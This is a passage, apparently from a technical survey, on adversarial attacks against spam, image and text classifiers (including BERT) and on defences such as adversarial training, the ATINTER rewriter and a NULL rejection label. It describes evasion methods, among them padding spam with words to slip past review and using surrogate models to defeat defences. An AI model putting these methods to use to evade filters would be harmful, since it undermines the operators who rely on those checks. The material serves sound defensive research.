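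This defence misses confident errors. A spammer who sends the emails that the surrogate most confidently labels legitimate will mostly avoid review. An attacker who alters inputs can move their scores past the review range. Suppose people check every email that the toy filter scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The spam email with three instances of "free" and four of "meeting" scores 0.27, so a person sees it. Adding a fifth "meeting" lowers the score to 0.12, and the filter delivers the email without review. For this reason, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, reject low confidence as a test for altered inputs.

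### Training on altered inputs

The usual defence against alteration is adversarial training. For a training input $x$ with correct label $y$ and an altered version $x^*$, the training minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the unaltered input gets. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, which Hosseini and colleagues cite, this cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary images was below 1%, so altered images remained far more dangerous.

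If the target trains only on inputs altered to fool itself, it may learn to resist only one way of altering them. The defender can instead train it on inputs altered using several models, which are closer to what it will face in a transfer attack. But the attacker may use a surrogate unlike any of those models, trained on different data. Mamede and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark that examined such mismatches across five deepfake detectors, three attacks and two datasets. The benefits of adversarial training became less reliable when the attacker's data differed from the target's.

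Adversarial training can still work very well against transfer attacks, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues found with ResNet-50 image classifiers. The evidence for text is much weaker, as a comparison in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) shows. In each cell, the first figure is a BERT classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts, and the second is the share of attacked texts on which TextFooler failed with unlimited queries.

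| Texts | No defence | Adversarial training | Rewriting each text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 92.4%, 4.8% | 88.4%, 5.7% | 92.0%, 24.0% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 84.2%, 10.7% | 84.2%, 11.3% | 84.3%, 21.1% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.5%, 1.1% | 80.8%, 2.7% | 83.0%, 16.1% |
| News | 94.9%, 18.2% | 94.1%, 19.1% | 94.7%, 73.0% |

Adversarial training stopped at most 1.6% more of TextFooler's attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by up to four points. TextFooler is a harsher test than a transfer attack because it can keep trying new words on the defended target until something works. A text prepared on a surrogate and sent once might fail more often.

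### Undoing the alteration

The last column of the table shows Gupta and colleagues' own defence, ATINTER. It puts a second language model, T5, in front of the classifier to rewrite each incoming text. They trained T5 to recover the original text from versions that TextFooler had altered. TextFooler changes one word at a time, so the training data included every intermediate version as well as the final one. It also included unaltered texts, which T5 had to leave unchanged.

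An operator can add the rewriter to an existing classifier without retraining either. A rewriter trained to protect BERT also helped protect three other models on the same film-review sentences, lowering the attack success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Even so, TextFooler still succeeded on 74.9% of texts against RoBERTa, 81.0% against ALBERT and 82.2% against DistilBERT.

The rewriter also helped against attacks it hadn't been trained on, including DeepWordBug's misspellings. It made almost no difference to BAE on film reviews, perhaps because BAE chooses replacement words differently from TextFooler. Larger rewriters worked better. The average failure rate across five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

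For honest users, the rewriter reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most 0.7 points for the three other models, but it slowed classification more noticeably. Classifying a text took 95 milliseconds with the rewriter, compared with 22 for a rival defence that retrains the classifier. The rewriter can't help against a selection attack, since it is supposed to leave unaltered texts as they are. It may also do little against spam that a language model has rewritten from scratch, because there is no ordinary original to restore.

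### A label for suspect inputs

A target can also refuse altered inputs without trying to repair them. Hosseini and colleagues gave their image classifiers an extra label, NULL, which means "not a valid input". To train a classifier to use it, they:

1. train the classifier on ordinary images for a short time;
2. attack it and record what share of the images they can get misclassified by changing a given number of pixels;
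3. use that share as the NULL probability for training images with that many altered pixels;
4. continue training on a mixture of ordinary and altered images.

If an attacker could fool the classifier on 30% of images by changing 5% of the pixels, an image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.3. Most of the remaining 0.7 goes to the true label. Slightly altered images therefore keep most of their probability on the true label, while heavily altered ones have most of it on NULL, so the classifier doesn't reject every image that is slightly unusual.

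On handwritten digits, no altered images transferred to the protected classifier, and its accuracy on ordinary digits rose slightly, from 99.35% to 99.46%. On traffic signs, the transfer rate was close to zero when the attacker changed a few pixels and below 10% when the attacker changed every pixel slightly. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.77% to 97.37%, which means the classifier refused or misclassified about 50 more of the 12,630 signs.

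Training the classifier to recognise signs of alteration catches some confident errors that checking only inputs near the threshold would miss, because it doesn't rely on low confidence. But it depends on altered inputs looking different from ordinary ones. Scattered grey pixels make a digit look unusual, but a review still looks ordinary when "terrific" replaces "wonderful". Inputs that the attacker selected without altering them show no signs of alteration.

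### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may do well in a test only because the attacker hasn't adapted to it. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, which trains a network so that small changes to an input hardly affect its output. This leaves almost no gradient for an attacker to follow. Other researchers showed that an attacker who knows the network's parameters can undo this effect. An attacker with a surrogate doesn't need to undo it, because they use the surrogate's gradient instead, and Hosseini and colleagues found that distillation gave no protection against such attackers.

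Hosseini and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who queried the protected classifier. The classifier labelled most of the attacker's altered images NULL, so the attacker learned little about its boundaries, even after adding a NULL label to the surrogate. But an attacker who sent only ordinary images would get ordinary labels back and could train a surrogate on those. In a more demanding test, the attacker would use the surrogate to search for images that avoid both the true label and NULL. Hosseini and colleagues mention that attackers could similarly defeat an earlier defence by fooling the classifier and its separate detector at once.

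Gupta and colleagues let TextFooler query the rewriter and classifier together, so its search could partly adapt to the defence. They didn't try an attack on the rewriter itself, which they expect to be difficult because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, not the rewriter's. But an attacker could train a surrogate to imitate the combined system, using that system's answers.

### Keeping the model secret

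All of these defences are stronger if the attacker doesn't know what the target is. In Mamede and colleagues' tests on deepfake detectors, AutoAttack fooled the average target on 91.9% of images when the attacker could use any other detector as a surrogate and keep the best result for each image. Without surrogates that shared the target's design or all of its training data, the rate fell to 29.7%. Secrecy helped much less against their other attack, CW–EOT, which fell from 90.0% to 62.6%.

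Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding the details of a model and its data doesn't establish that the model is robust. But these figures are upper bounds that assume the attacker can see which attempts work. Secrecy therefore helps most when the attacker gets few attempts and no feedback, which is rarely the case with spam.

An attacker may also need very little information. Hosseini and colleagues' attackers had no access to the target. They trained a surrogate on 100 labelled digits, used another 50 to check it, and tried to make an undefended network give a particular wrong answer. They succeeded 66% of the time by changing 10% of the pixels and 78% by changing 20%. An operator can hide a model's design and training data but not its task, and these attackers needed only to know the task and have a few labelled examples.
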